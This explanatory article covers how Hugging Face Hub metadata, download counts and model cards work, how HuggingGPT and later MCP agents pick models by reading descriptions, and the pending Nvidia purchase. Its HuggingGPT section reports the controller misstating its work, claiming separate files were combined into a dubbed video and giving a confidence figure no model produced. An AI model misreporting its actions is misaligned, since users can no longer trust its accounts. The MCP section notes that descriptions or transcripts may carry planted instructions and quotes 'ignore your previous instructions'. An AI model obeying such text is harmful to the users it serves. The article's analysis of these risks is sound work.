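# Choosing and running AI models from Hugging Face: how model cards and descriptions are used, and how far they can be trusted

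## What the Hugging Face Hub holds and what a program can read from it

The Hugging Face Hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download AI models, datasets and demo applications (called Spaces). Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face, the company behind it, in New York in 2016, according to DW. The Hub's models are open, so a user can download a whole model, run it on their own machine and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow this with their closed models.

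Many people come to the Hub looking for a model to use in a larger product. For example, a developer whose product has to transcribe phone calls and then sort the transcripts by subject can use an existing model for each task without training either. The developer chooses the models based on what their uploaders wrote about them. Increasingly, programs read these descriptions instead of developers, so it matters what information the Hub holds about a model and who put it there.

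The Hub is too large to browse. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, reported more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users. The front page of Hugging Face's own documentation for the Hub lists over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, the Hub's name for applications. If that page is out of date, that would explain its lower count of models but hardly its higher counts of datasets and applications, so the two companies probably count differently. Their round numbers are reliable only as orders of magnitude. *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, by Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues, reports that the number of models grew from about 0.5 million in February 2024 to 1.4 million in March 2025.

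### One repository, piece by piece

Each model, such as the French language model `camembert-base`, has a repository, a versioned folder that holds its files and description. Most of the repository's size comes from the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored in one or more large files. Some weight file formats can run code when a user opens them. The repository normally also has a small file named `config.json`, which records how to assemble the weights into a working model. The model card, `README.md`, is a page of text in which the uploader describes what the model is, what it is for and how well it performs.

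The card begins with a short block of metadata in a fixed format that software can read. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* reproduces the block from `camembert-base`, which gives the language as `fr`, the licence as `mit` and the training dataset as `oscar`. The Hub parses these lines and lists the model as a French model under the MIT licence, trained on the Oscar dataset. This process does not involve examining the weights, so if the uploader had typed `de`, the Hub would presumably have listed the same model as German.

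The block doesn't include the task tag, the field that names the kind of job a model does. For models that work with transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, the Hub infers the tag from `config.json`, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, and the uploader can override it in the card. The web form for editing metadata checks that the tag is valid, but a valid tag can still be wrong for the model. People also correct some metadata by hand. In *Add pipeline tag to metadata*, nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, proposes the tag `other` for a repository that had none, because it holds a specialised statistical model rather than an ordinary language model. He submitted the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that the repository's owner can accept or leave alone.

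The repository also keeps its history, and every change creates a new version identified by a long string called a commit hash. The code sample in Hugging Face's *Dataset Viewer* fetches `config.json` from `google/pegasus-xsum` at a specific hash. A program that doesn't specify a hash gets the current version, which may change even though the repository's name stays the same.

The table sorts the pieces by where they come from.

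| Piece | Who supplies it | What the Hub does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and `config.json` | Uploader | Stores and serves them |
| Text of the model card | Uploader | Displays it as the repository's front page |
| Language, licence, training datasets | Uploader | Turns them into search filters |
| Task tag | Hub for transformers models, otherwise the uploader or a library | Uses it as a search filter and to choose the demo widget |
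| Parent model | Uploader | Links the two pages and infers the type of relation |
| Evaluation scores | Uploader | Displays them in a widget |
| Likes | Other users | Adds them up over the model's lifetime |
| Downloads, trending score, version history | Hub | Computes them |

*Model Cards* does not describe any step in which someone checks the uploader's entries against the weights. The computed fields also have gaps. Suryani and colleagues could not work out how the Hub calculates the trending score, which ranged from 0 to 999 in their data. The creation date is unreliable for older models because the Hub only began recording it on March 2, 2022, and gave every earlier model that same date. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found this when they collected the metadata of 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

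A program that searches the Hub gets each model's metadata in the results but has to request the model card separately. The Hub's API, an interface through which software can query it, returns lists of up to 1,000 models at a time. The record for each model contains its name, likes, downloads, trending score, task tag, software library, creation date and a list of tags. Some tags have prefixes that show what they describe, such as `license:` before the licence and `base_model:finetune:` before the name of the parent model. Laufer and colleagues had to request the cards one by one, and the cards made up most of their data. The full collection was about 10 gigabytes, compared with roughly 500 megabytes without the cards. Even if the uploader filled in nothing, the record is not blank. Suryani and colleagues found that the tag list of such a model still contains an entry like `region:us`, which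 gives no information about the model.

### Where the model card came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as something stricter than a README. In the definition that Replicate's *A new template for model READMEs* quotes, model cards are short documents that "provide benchmarked evaluation in a variety of conditions", such as across the cultural and demographic groups relevant to the intended use. The card should also disclose how its makers intended the model to be used and how they evaluated it. The original card was therefore largely a report of test results, broken down finely enough to show where the model fails.

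Hugging Face adopted the name "model card". It first kept the cards together in the code repository of the transformers library, then moved each one into its own model's repository. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* identifies this move from the record of changes. Since then, a repository's README and its model card have been the same file. Mitchell herself worked on the Hub's version. In *Model Card Guidebook*, Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022) published an updated template, an annotated copy explaining how to fill in each part, and a tool for people who do not program.

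The template still asks for intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, but uploaders can ignore it. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no card. On the Hub, the metadata block at the top of the card also feeds the search filters, so an uploader who wants people to find the model has a reason to fill in the task and language. The filters give uploaders no similar reason to test the model on several groups of users and write up the failures, which Mitchell and colleagues had cared about most.

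### Parents and descendants

A large share of the repositories hold models derived from one or more existing models, called parents. The Hub distinguishes four kinds of derived model. A finetune is the parent after additional training, usually on a narrower task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works on top of the parent. A quantization stores the parent's weights at lower precision, so the model takes less memory. A merge combines the weights of two or more parents.

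IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants on the Hub when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Eighteen of them, five finetunes and 13 quantizations, were made directly from IBM's original. Only two of the 18, both finetunes, had descendants of their own, and one had many more than the other. The family spanned five generations, and developers outside IBM made many of the models in it.

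A search for Granite can turn up a great-grandchild of IBM's model that several strangers have retrained or compressed in turn, while any test results IBM published apply to the original. The descendant may behave much the same, as a lightly quantized model often does, or quite differently, and the family tree doesn't show which. Its licence may also differ from the original's.

The tree depends on uploaders naming each model's parent in the `base_model` metadata field. The Hub then infers whether the new model is a finetune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge, unless the uploader sets that too. Laufer and colleagues drew their trees from these documented links. A derived model looks like an original if its uploader left the field empty, so 146 is best read as the number of declared descendants.

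### How the Hub counts downloads

The download count records requests to a server. It looks more like hard evidence than any other field in the record because the Hub computes it and the uploader cannot simply type it in. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a repository may contain dozens of files, so the Hub counts a download each time someone requests one of certain "query files". By default, the query file is `config.json` or one of a few similar files. Individual libraries can have their own rule. For NeMo, for example, the Hub counts requests for files that end in `.nemo`.

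The Hub counts HEAD requests as well as GET requests. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only information about it, such as its size, so the counter can go up without anyone downloading anything. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one IP address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download. The page on models mentions no such grouping. If a company runs a model on 50 servers, and each server requests `config.json` once a day when it restarts, the company adds 1,500 downloads a month under the rule for models.

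The file format can also raise or lower the download count. In repositories with GGUF files, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, every such file counts, so copying a whole repository with eight of them registers eight downloads. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, users who fetch only the weights may not be counted if the repository has no recognised query file or their software never requests it.

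Suryani and colleagues note that the downloads field once gave a model's cumulative total and now covers only the last month, so a figure from an old article can't be compared with one on the site today. There is a separate all-time count, but in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who saved the figure every day reports that it sometimes fell, which a running total should never do.

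The download count still has some use. Almost half of the models in Suryani and colleagues' collection had no downloads, and the gap between zero and a million surely means something. The count roughly measures how often software requested a file last month, not how well the model worked for the people running that software.

### Who owns the shelf

Hugging Face controls the Hub's search order, trending scores and filters. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* breaks this down into $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion to retain its staff. Estrada (2026) calculated that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million, and concluded that Nvidia is paying more for a central position in open AI than for the present business.

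In its announcement, Nvidia promises that the Hub will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the question to watch is whether Nvidia will still steer developers toward its own products. The concern has some basis, because Nvidia would own the catalogue in which its models compete with everyone else's. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models there. It made no commitment in the announcement about how the Hub ranks search results. Outside researchers could not establish the formula for the Hub's trending score, so a small bias toward Nvidia's models would be hard to detect.

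Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that the US Justice Department had asked whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face would let it capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. Stan (2026) covered the news on October 28 in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may not lead to any action. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned less than two weeks later, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the turmoil had not derailed the plan. As of December 4, 2026, the sale was still expected to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators clear it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

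### Descriptions and measurements

Most of what the Hub holds about a model is description, which is someone's claim about what the model does. A measurement records what the model did on particular inputs under stated conditions, and another person can repeat it.

Measured results and uploaders' claims are easy to confuse on the Hub because model cards contain numbers. Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of Yi-34B, a language model from the Chinese company 01.AI, whose metadata can include a score of 64.59 on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of reasoning questions. The entry lists its source as the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, so a reader can look for the test run behind the score. Without the two lines that name the source, the widget would still show the score, but it would be an unsourced claim by the uploader.

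## Letting a language model choose: HuggingGPT step by step

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a controller, the language model that plans the work and chooses which other models to run. A user types a request in ordinary language. The controller splits it into tasks, picks a model from the Hub for each one, and writes the reply after those models have run. The controller could handle only text, so models from the Hub handled all pictures, sound and video.

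The controller chooses a model by reading its function description, a short text about what the model does, without trying the model first. Shen and colleagues chose the Hub because uploaders had already written good descriptions in their model cards, and writing them for a large number of models would have taken a lot of work. Adding a model is also easy, because it requires only a description and no changes to the rest of the system.

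The main controllers in the experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the planning scores below are out of date. The selection method is still relevant because even a better controller would have to rely on what uploaders wrote about their models.

### One request through the four stages

One of the paper's examples is the request "read the image example.jpg for me", where the image shows an invoice number. In the planning stage, the controller turned this into a list of two tasks in JSON, a text format that programs can read:

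```json
[
  {"task": "image-to-text", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
   "args": {"image": "example.jpg"}},
  {"task": "text-to-speech", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
   "args": {"text": "resource-0"}}
]
```

The `dep` field lists the tasks that must finish before this one can start, and `-1` means there are none. Task 1 depends on task 0, and `resource-0` (in angle brackets in the original) is a placeholder for whatever task 0 produces. The controller must take its task names from a fixed list of 24, and its prompt contains several sample requests with their correct plans. Planning therefore works only if the request fits those 24 tasks and the controller interprets it correctly. "Read" could have meant transcribing the number or speaking it aloud, and the controller planned for both.

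Next comes model selection, which happens separately for each task. The controller receives a list of candidates, each with a name, some metadata and a description. The paper doesn't print the list for this request, but two entries for task 0 would have looked roughly like this, going by what the paper reports about the two models elsewhere:

```json
{"model_id": "nlpconnect/vit-gpt2-image-captioning",
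 "metadata": "...",
 "description": "This is an image captioning model ..."}
{"model_id": "microsoft/trocr-base-printed",
 "metadata": "...",
 "description": "... fine-tuned on the SROIE dataset ..."}
```

In the selection prompt, Shen and colleagues instruct the controller to pick the most appropriate model from the list and output only its name and a reason, as `{"id": "...", "reason": "..."}`. The controller picked `microsoft/trocr-base-printed`, and its reply included the explanation that this model had been fine-tuned on SROIE, a collection of scanned receipts.

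The language model chose well, probably because of the description. Both models count as image-to-text, but one describes photographs and the other reads printed characters. The captioning model might have returned something like "a white sheet of paper with writing on it", and the user would have heard that read aloud.

In the execution stage, HuggingGPT ran the chosen model on the image and got `INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305`. It replaced the placeholder with this text and passed the text to `facebook/fastspeech2-en-ljspeech`, which produced an audio file. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. HuggingGPT uses a local copy of the chosen model if there is one, and otherwise calls the model on a cloud service. None of the four stages checks an output before the next model uses it, so if the first model had misread a digit, the audio would have included the wrong digit.

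The controller then writes a response in ordinary language, using the original request, the plan, the names of the chosen models and their outputs. In this case, the response gave the invoice number, named both models and pointed to the audio file.

### The selection rule

A prompt has room for only a limited amount of text, so the controller can't read the description of every model on the Hub. HuggingGPT narrows the field before the controller sees anything:

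1. Keep the models whose task type matches the task in the plan.
2. Rank them by number of downloads on the Hub.
3. Keep the top *K* as candidates.
4. Give the controller the metadata and descriptions of those *K* models and have it choose one.

People often follow much the same routine by hand. *Choosing a Hugging Face Model*, a guide from University of Virginia Research Computing, recommends filtering by task, checking downloads and reading the model card, but warns that a more popular model isn't always better. Unlike HuggingGPT's controller, a person following the guide can still consider less popular models.

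The task filter works only if the tag is both correct and narrow enough. The image-to-text tag covers two rather different jobs, as the invoice example showed. The tag for tabular classification, which means sorting the rows of a table into categories, is worse. The example model that Shen and colleagues list for it is `matth/flowformer`, whose description begins "Automatic detection of blast cells in ALL data", where ALL is a form of leukaemia. A user who wants to sort a table of customers needs a different model, but can't tell that from the tag.

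The HuggingGPT paper justifies ranking models by downloads in a footnote, which says that, to some extent, "we think the downloads can reflect the popularity and quality of the ...". It gives no evidence that downloads reflect quality. The download figure is a count of server requests, and whether it also tracks quality has to be measured.

The cut at *K* has the largest effect of the four steps. The Hub held about 200,000 models in 2023. If *K* were 10, a controller with 24 task types could reach at most 240 of them at any one time. A model uploaded last week would have few downloads and probably wouldn't make the list, however good it was. The candidates would also change with the download counts, so the same request could lead to a different model a month later. There may also be a feedback loop, since fetching popular models adds to their counts.

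The last step assumes that the descriptions are true and informative enough to tell the candidates apart. Shen and colleagues mention that descriptions cover function, architecture, languages, domains and licence, but they don't mention test results. Several of the descriptions they print would be little help in comparing models. For example, the one for `google/flan-t5-xl` begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything", which is promotional, and the one for `gpt2` begins "Pretrained model on English", which describes a great many models.

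### Reasons and replies

The controller has to give a reason for each choice, so a person could read the reason and object, but the reason may be poorly supported. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how many objects are in a photograph of an airport. The controller picks `facebook/detr-resnet-101` on the grounds that it was trained on a popular object detection dataset and "has the highest number of downloads". Downloads therefore count twice, once when HuggingGPT draws up the list and again when the controller chooses from it. In the same reply, the controller says the captioning model "works better in this case", although HuggingGPT had run no other captioning model on the picture.

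The final reply can also be wrong about what the system did. One user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. The plan had one task to make a video from the title and another to turn the title into speech, and they produced two separate files. The controller's reply described these as combined into a dubbed video, although no task in the plan combined them. The speech model, `facebook/tts_transformer-es-css10`, was also an odd choice, because `es` is the code for Spanish and the title was in English. A filter on the language field would probably have excluded it, but the selection rule filters only on the task.

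A third example involves a picture of a tiger. The image classifier labelled it a tiger with a score of 0.89, while the captioning model described "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock". A third model, asked what the animal was doing, gave "sitting" a score of 0.83 and "laying down" 0.74. The controller answered that the animal was a tiger and was lying down. This may well be right, but the user had no way to know that the controller had rejected the caption's zebra and the higher-scoring posture. The reply also gave 77.8% as its confidence in the posture, a number that appears in none of the models' outputs.

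### How well it worked

Shen and colleagues measured planning in most detail. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5 named the same task as GPT-4 in 52.62% of cases. This figure measures agreement between two language models, so they also had human experts write plans for 46 complex requests. Of these, 24 needed a sequential plan, where the tasks form a chain, and 22 needed a graph, where tasks can branch and join.

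| Controller | Sequential plans correct | Graph plans correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0% | 4.17% |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.45% | 10.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18% | 20.83% |
| GPT-4 | 41.36% | 58.33% |

GPT-4 was clearly the best planner of the four, but it still got more than half of the sequential requests wrong. The test sets were so small that a single request changes a score by more than four percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4's two scores is weak evidence that graph requests are easier. The scoring was also lenient because it covered only task types and ignored arguments, so a plan with the right tasks could count as correct even if it sent the wrong picture to one of them.

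Model selection appears only in the human evaluation. The authors drew three to five tasks at a time from Hugging Face's task list and wrote a request around them, which gave 130 requests in all. Three experts then rated HuggingGPT's work on three measures, which the paper's appendix defines:

- **Passing rate:** whether the planned tasks or the selected model can run successfully.
- **Rationality:** whether the planned tasks or the selected tools fit the request in a sensible way.
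- **Success rate:** whether the final result satisfies the user's request.

With GPT-3.5 as the controller, model selection had a passing rate of 93.89% and a rationality rate of 84.29%. The corresponding rates for planning were 91.22% and 78.47%. The final success rate was only 63.08%, or about 82 of the 130 requests.

The lower final figure is roughly what one would expect when errors accumulate across stages. If sensible planning and sensible selection were independent, both would happen in about 66% of cases (0.78 × 0.84). This is only a plausibility check, because the paper doesn't trace individual failures to a stage. But it suggests that a system can perform fairly well at each stage and still fail in more than a third of cases.

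The 84.29% measures how often the experts found the chosen model reasonable for the request. An expert could call an object-detection model a rational choice for counting objects without knowing whether another detector on the Hub counts them better. The evaluation didn't include running the rejected candidates, checking the descriptions against the models' behaviour, or comparing the controller with a simple rule, such as always taking the most downloaded candidate. If that rule had done as well, the descriptions would have added nothing to the choice.

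### Does the controller use the descriptions?

In *Towards Robust Multi-Modal Reasoning via Model Selection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a small test of model selection, using prompts built the way HuggingGPT's source code builds them. They gave the controller 100 questions about images, of five different kinds, and a list of seven models that answer questions about pictures. The controller chose `vilt-b32-finetuned-vqa`, the first model on the list, all 100 times.

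The test shows that the controller did not adapt its choice to the question. That looks bad for selection by description, but the 100 questions all belonged to one task type, so using one model for all of them may have been reasonable. Liu and colleagues also don't report shuffling the list, so it is unclear whether the controller chose the first model because of its description or its position.

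Their main experiment shows that adapting would have been worthwhile. Their system answers a question about an image in several steps, using a model that locates objects and a model that answers questions. They had ten candidates for one job and seven for the other. They ran all 70 possible pairs on 8,426 questions and recorded which pairs succeeded on each one, so they could score any selection method against the results. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the chosen pair succeeded, for all questions and for two of the five kinds. A "query" is an open question, such as how tall a chair is, and a "compare" question asks, for instance, whether two objects have the same colour.

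| How the pair was chosen | All | Query | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.51 | 45.36 | 71.29 |
| Newest and largest models | 61.66 | 58.64 | 61.29 |
| Best average on past questions | 63.58 | 51.07 | 77.42 |
| Trained selector | 68.70 | 59.53 | 76.45 |

Liu and colleagues used the "newest and largest" rule in place of HuggingGPT's download ranking, which they couldn't apply because some of their models weren't on the Hub. The rule beat random choice by about five points overall but did ten points worse than random on compare questions. A rule that ignores the input can help with one kind of question and hurt with another, which an overall average doesn't show.

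The trained selector is a small model that learned from the recorded runs. It uses the image, the question, a candidate pair and the order of the steps to estimate whether that pair will succeed. It added about 0.09 seconds to a job that took 0.62. Training it requires first running the candidates on many questions with known answers. With 80% of the training questions removed, the selector's score fell to 64.67%, barely above the best fixed pair.

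A perfect selector would score 100% because the evaluation excludes every question on which all 70 pairs failed. It also excludes those on which all 70 succeeded. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing selection methods, but they don't measure how often such a system succeeds in ordinary use.

### Other early systems

Several other researchers working on the same problem in 2023 trusted the Hub's descriptions less. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write the line of code that loads a suitable model. They counted 203,681 models on the Hub and found that many had poor documentation or an empty card. So they kept only the 20 most downloaded models in each category, 925 in total, and rewrote each card as a record with fixed fields, including what the model does, what it needs to run, example code and performance.

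The Gorilla results show why a controller needs a catalogue. Without one, GPT-4 invented a call to a nonexistent model or function on 37.16% of the Hugging Face questions, and Gorilla did so on 10.95%. Gorilla's accuracy was 71.68%, against 19.80% for GPT-4. GPT-4 and the other models were scored more leniently than Gorilla, because they only had to name the right category, so the difference in scoring doesn't explain Gorilla's lead.

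A language model can do worse with the wrong document than with none. When Patil and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct record for each question, its accuracy rose to 85.07%. When a standard keyword search picked the record, accuracy dropped to 16.48%, slightly below the score with no record. GPT-4 could use a correct description well enough, but the search usually gave it the wrong one. HuggingGPT's filter and download ranking likewise choose which descriptions the language model sees, and Shen and colleagues did not test them separately.

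Patil and colleagues also tested requests that set a condition, such as asking for an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on a standard test. They used a much smaller catalogue, Torch Hub, and included only the roughly 65% of its models whose cards stated an accuracy figure. GPT-3.5 met the accuracy condition in 43.66% of cases from memory and in 69.01% when given the correct record.

*Prompt2Model*, a system that finds a model on the Hub and then trains it further for the user's task, searches all the descriptions instead of a short list. *Prompt2Model* (2023) characterises those descriptions as sparse and full of template text, often with only a few words about the model itself. To get around this, a language model first writes an imaginary description of the ideal model, and the system looks for real descriptions that resemble it. Each model's score is

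$$\text{text match} \times \log(\text{downloads} + 1).$$

Downloads count for less here than in HuggingGPT. A model with a million downloads gets only about three times the weight of a model with a hundred, so a much better description can outweigh popularity. But a model with no downloads scores zero however good its description is, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. That would rule out almost half of the models in Suryani and colleagues' collection.

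Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMatrix.AI*, proposed improving the descriptions themselves. In their plan, every tool on a shared platform would be documented in the same format, with a name, a list of inputs and outputs, a description and optional instructions for using the tool alone or with others. The system would also check that each result satisfies the request, which HuggingGPT does not do. After each job, a tool's developer would learn whether the tool had worked and could correct any misleading documentation. This was a position paper with worked examples, and Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback makes descriptions more accurate.

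Systems still ask a language model to choose a model, much as HuggingGPT did. In *SEMAG* (2026), a system for writing code, one agent reads the task and a discussion of it, then names the most suitable language model and gives a reason in JSON. Its prompt doesn't list or describe any candidates, so the agent has to rely on what it learned about them in training. A second agent then looks for that name in a list of available models and picks the newest version.

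## How AI agents search the Hub and run models on it now

In 2026 an AI agent usually reaches the Hub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants find and call outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it by June 2025, according to Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point* (2025). Shen and colleagues had to build HuggingGPT's connection to the Hub themselves, but any assistant that supports MCP can connect to any MCP server.

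An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client is the part of an assistant, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, that uses them. When the client connects, it requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and arguments. The client then passes this list to the language model with the user's request. This step takes only a few lines in the sample code of Cloudflare's *MCP*. To use a tool, the language model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the client sends the call and brings back the result. As in HuggingGPT, the language model is the controller and still chooses what to call by reading descriptions.

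### The official server

Hugging Face runs an MCP server for the Hub. According to Hugging Face, most tasks need only one built-in tool, `hf_fs`, which lets an assistant browse the Hub and search Spaces and documentation by meaning instead of exact words. Users can switch on other tools that create repositories and write files to them, run jobs on Hugging Face's machines, or open sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. An agent could use a job or a sandbox to run a model that has no Space. Because agents can write to repositories, other agents may have written some of the descriptions an agent reads.

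A listing on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows what a controller reads about the server's search tools. The repository search tool, `hub_repo_search`, takes search words and filter tags. It can sort results by trending score, downloads, likes, creation date or date of last change, none of which measures how well a model works. HuggingGPT's shortlist followed a fixed rule, but now the controller picks the search words, the sort order and the number of results, so two agents with the same request may see different candidates.

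A smaller MCP server, whose code is public as a Space on Hugging Face, lets the controller search for models and read their cards. Its search tool returns only model names, 20 by default, in order of trending score, so the controller has to decide from the names which models to examine further. A second tool fetches a model's metadata, and a third puts the complete model card into the controller's context, the text that the controller works from. The code doesn't shorten the card or separate the uploader's claims from anything else in it.

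Some of the official server's tools work without an account. Creating repositories, running jobs, opening sandboxes and calling Spaces that the user hasn't added require a login, according to the copy of the server's README in Glama's *Hugging Face MCP Server*. The settings page determines which tools the server advertises, but it isn't a reliable safety control, because a client that already knows the name of an unadvertised built-in tool may still be able to call it, according to the same README. Someone who runs their own copy of the server can block a tool completely.

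Developers can build their own agents with smolagents, a small library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Agents on the Hub* describes two kinds of agent. A `ToolCallingAgent` writes each action as a block of JSON, much like HuggingGPT's controller, while a `CodeAgent` writes its actions in Python. Both can use tools from MCP servers, and the controller can be a model on the developer's own computer. Python is more flexible because one piece of code can call several tools and combine their results. However, the developer then has to run code that a language model has just written, which makes isolation more important.

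### How a Space becomes a function

Most Spaces with a web interface use Gradio, a Python library. The author of a Gradio Space can turn it into an MCP server by adding `mcp_server=True` to the line that launches it. Each function in the Space then becomes a tool. Gradio takes the tool's description from the function's docstring, a comment in which a programmer explains what the function does. Hugging Face's *Spaces as MCP servers* gives the example of a function that counts how often a letter occurs in a word. The controller would receive roughly this:

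```json
{"name": "letter_counter",
 "description": "Count occurrences of a letter in a word.",
 "arguments": {
   "word": "The word to search in",
   "letter": "The letter to count"}}
```

The controller doesn't see the code that does the counting. If the author changed the code to count vowels but left the docstring alone, the controller would read the same description as before.

Some docstrings were clearly not written for a controller. The Glama listing includes an image generator, Z-Image-Turbo, with a description in which the function runs when the user clicks the "Generate" button, though an agent has no button to click. The description also gives the model's name and the output format, but not which kinds of picture the model draws well.

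Other docstrings come from software. Hugging Face recommends AI tools for writing them. One of its employees, multimodalart, opened an automated pull request, *feat: Enable MCP*, that adds docstrings to another author's Space "for the downstream LLM to use". A language model may then be choosing a tool from a description that another language model wrote from the code. That description could well be more accurate than one its author wrote in a hurry, but it can't include test results that aren't in the code.

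### Dynamic Spaces

Users originally had to add each Space by hand, and they still can. They click the MCP badge on the Space, choose to add it to their tools and confirm. Anyone who adds a Space this way has at least seen its page.

With the "Dynamic Spaces" option, the assistant can find and call a Space during a conversation even if the user never added it. The user approves this ability once, in the settings, and the assistant then chooses which Space to use. An April 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* labelled the option experimental, but the label was gone by July.

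The server's README describes a health check for the catalogue of Spaces behind this option. The check confirms that a Space is running and that its list of functions loads. It never calls a function, so a transcription Space that returned the wrong words for every recording would pass.

### One request, from search to result

Suppose a user with Dynamic Spaces switched on asks an assistant to transcribe a recording. Hugging Face's sample prompts include a similar request, "Find a Space that can transcribe audio files." The table traces the user's request through five steps. The details vary between clients, but text written by strangers enters at four of the steps.

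| Step | Text by an unknown author that the controller reads | Where a person can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The client loads the tool list | Docstrings of any Spaces the user added earlier | When adding each Space |
| The controller searches for a transcription Space | Names and descriptions in the search results | Before the search, if the client asks |
| The controller looks up the chosen Space's functions | Docstrings and argument descriptions | Before the lookup, if the client asks |
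| The client sends the call, with the recording or a link to it | None | Before the call, if the client asks |
| The controller reads the result and writes a reply | The Space's output, including whatever the speakers said | Only after the controller has read the output, when the user sees the reply |

The fourth step matters most for privacy, because it sends the recording to code that a stranger wrote. It can also use up some of the user's daily quota for ZeroGPU, the shared Hugging Face graphics processors that many Spaces run on.

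Any of these text fields could contain instructions to the controller instead of an honest description. The transcript could also contain instructions. If someone in the recording said "ignore your previous instructions", perhaps as a joke, the controller would receive those words as text.

Whether a user has to approve a tool call depends mostly on the client. Many clients ask before each call, but users can often turn the question off, and people who see it many times a day probably stop reading it. MCP also lets a server ask the user a question during a call. None of the tools on Hugging Face's server used this feature in July 2025, and the simple request-and-response mode in which the company ran the server doesn't support it.

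The description of Glama's *search-spaces*, an older tool for finding Spaces, instructs the language model to show the user all the results and get guidance before making further calls. The corresponding description in the newer listing only includes an instruction to provide links to the Spaces. The older wording was a weak safeguard, since a model can ignore an instruction, but it gave the user a chance to intervene between the search and the next call.

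### What has changed since 2023

Today's agents often choose a Space, which is a model wrapped in somebody's code, rather than choosing a model directly as HuggingGPT's controller did. The Space's author may not be the model's author, may have changed the settings, and can replace the model without renaming the Space. A good model card for a speech model is therefore only indirect evidence about a Space described as using it.

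HuggingGPT ran some models locally, but agents can now run models on Hugging Face's machines through Spaces or jobs. The user then needs no graphics processor and doesn't have to open a stranger's weights on their own computer, but their data leaves that computer. An agent that downloads the model and runs it locally keeps the data off Hugging Face's machines but puts the stranger's files on the user's computer. In both cases, the language model controlling the agent usually runs on its provider's servers, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so anything it reads goes there too.

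Searching by meaning improves on filtering by task tag. The Hugging Face course on MCP describes the server's 2025 tools, which searched models by task, library, downloads and likes, and Spaces by what they could do. A search for "read printed receipts" might separate the two image-to-text models that HuggingGPT's filter grouped together. But the search compares the request with what the author wrote, so it finds the Space whose description matches best, which may not be the one that works best.

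### How much agents use the Hub

Hugging Face has published little on how often agents use the Hub. In *Building the Hugging Face MCP Server*, Hugging Face (2025) counted 164 kinds of client software connecting to the server in the first week of July 2025, about a month after launch. About half of them connected through the same bridging program.

The company also found roughly 100 control messages, such as requests for the tool list, for every tool call, so traffic to the server is a poor measure of use. A bug once made the code editor VS Code send requests to the server's address several times a second. The Hub's download counts don't measure agent use either, since they presumably count an agent's request for `config.json` like anyone else's.

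### When a separate model is worth calling

HuggingGPT's controller was limited to text, but many current controllers can read an invoice, describe a photograph or write code themselves, and some can process speech. Calling a separate model adds steps that can fail and puts more unknown text in the context. It makes sense only if the separate model does the job better, the controller can't produce the output at all, the data has to stay on the user's machine, or the job is so large that a small model would be much cheaper.

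*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can train language models. Each agent had ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to make a base model as good as possible at one benchmark. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions. The study used four base models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. It compared the agents' results with the official versions of the models, which the original developers had trained for general use.

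The narrow models beat the official ones in a few cases. On function calling, which requires turning a request into a correct call with exact arguments, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. Another narrow model, built on Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, scored 91%, against 84% for the official model, even though Hugging Face had trained that model for tool use. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was only 33% to 31%, and guessing would give about 25%.

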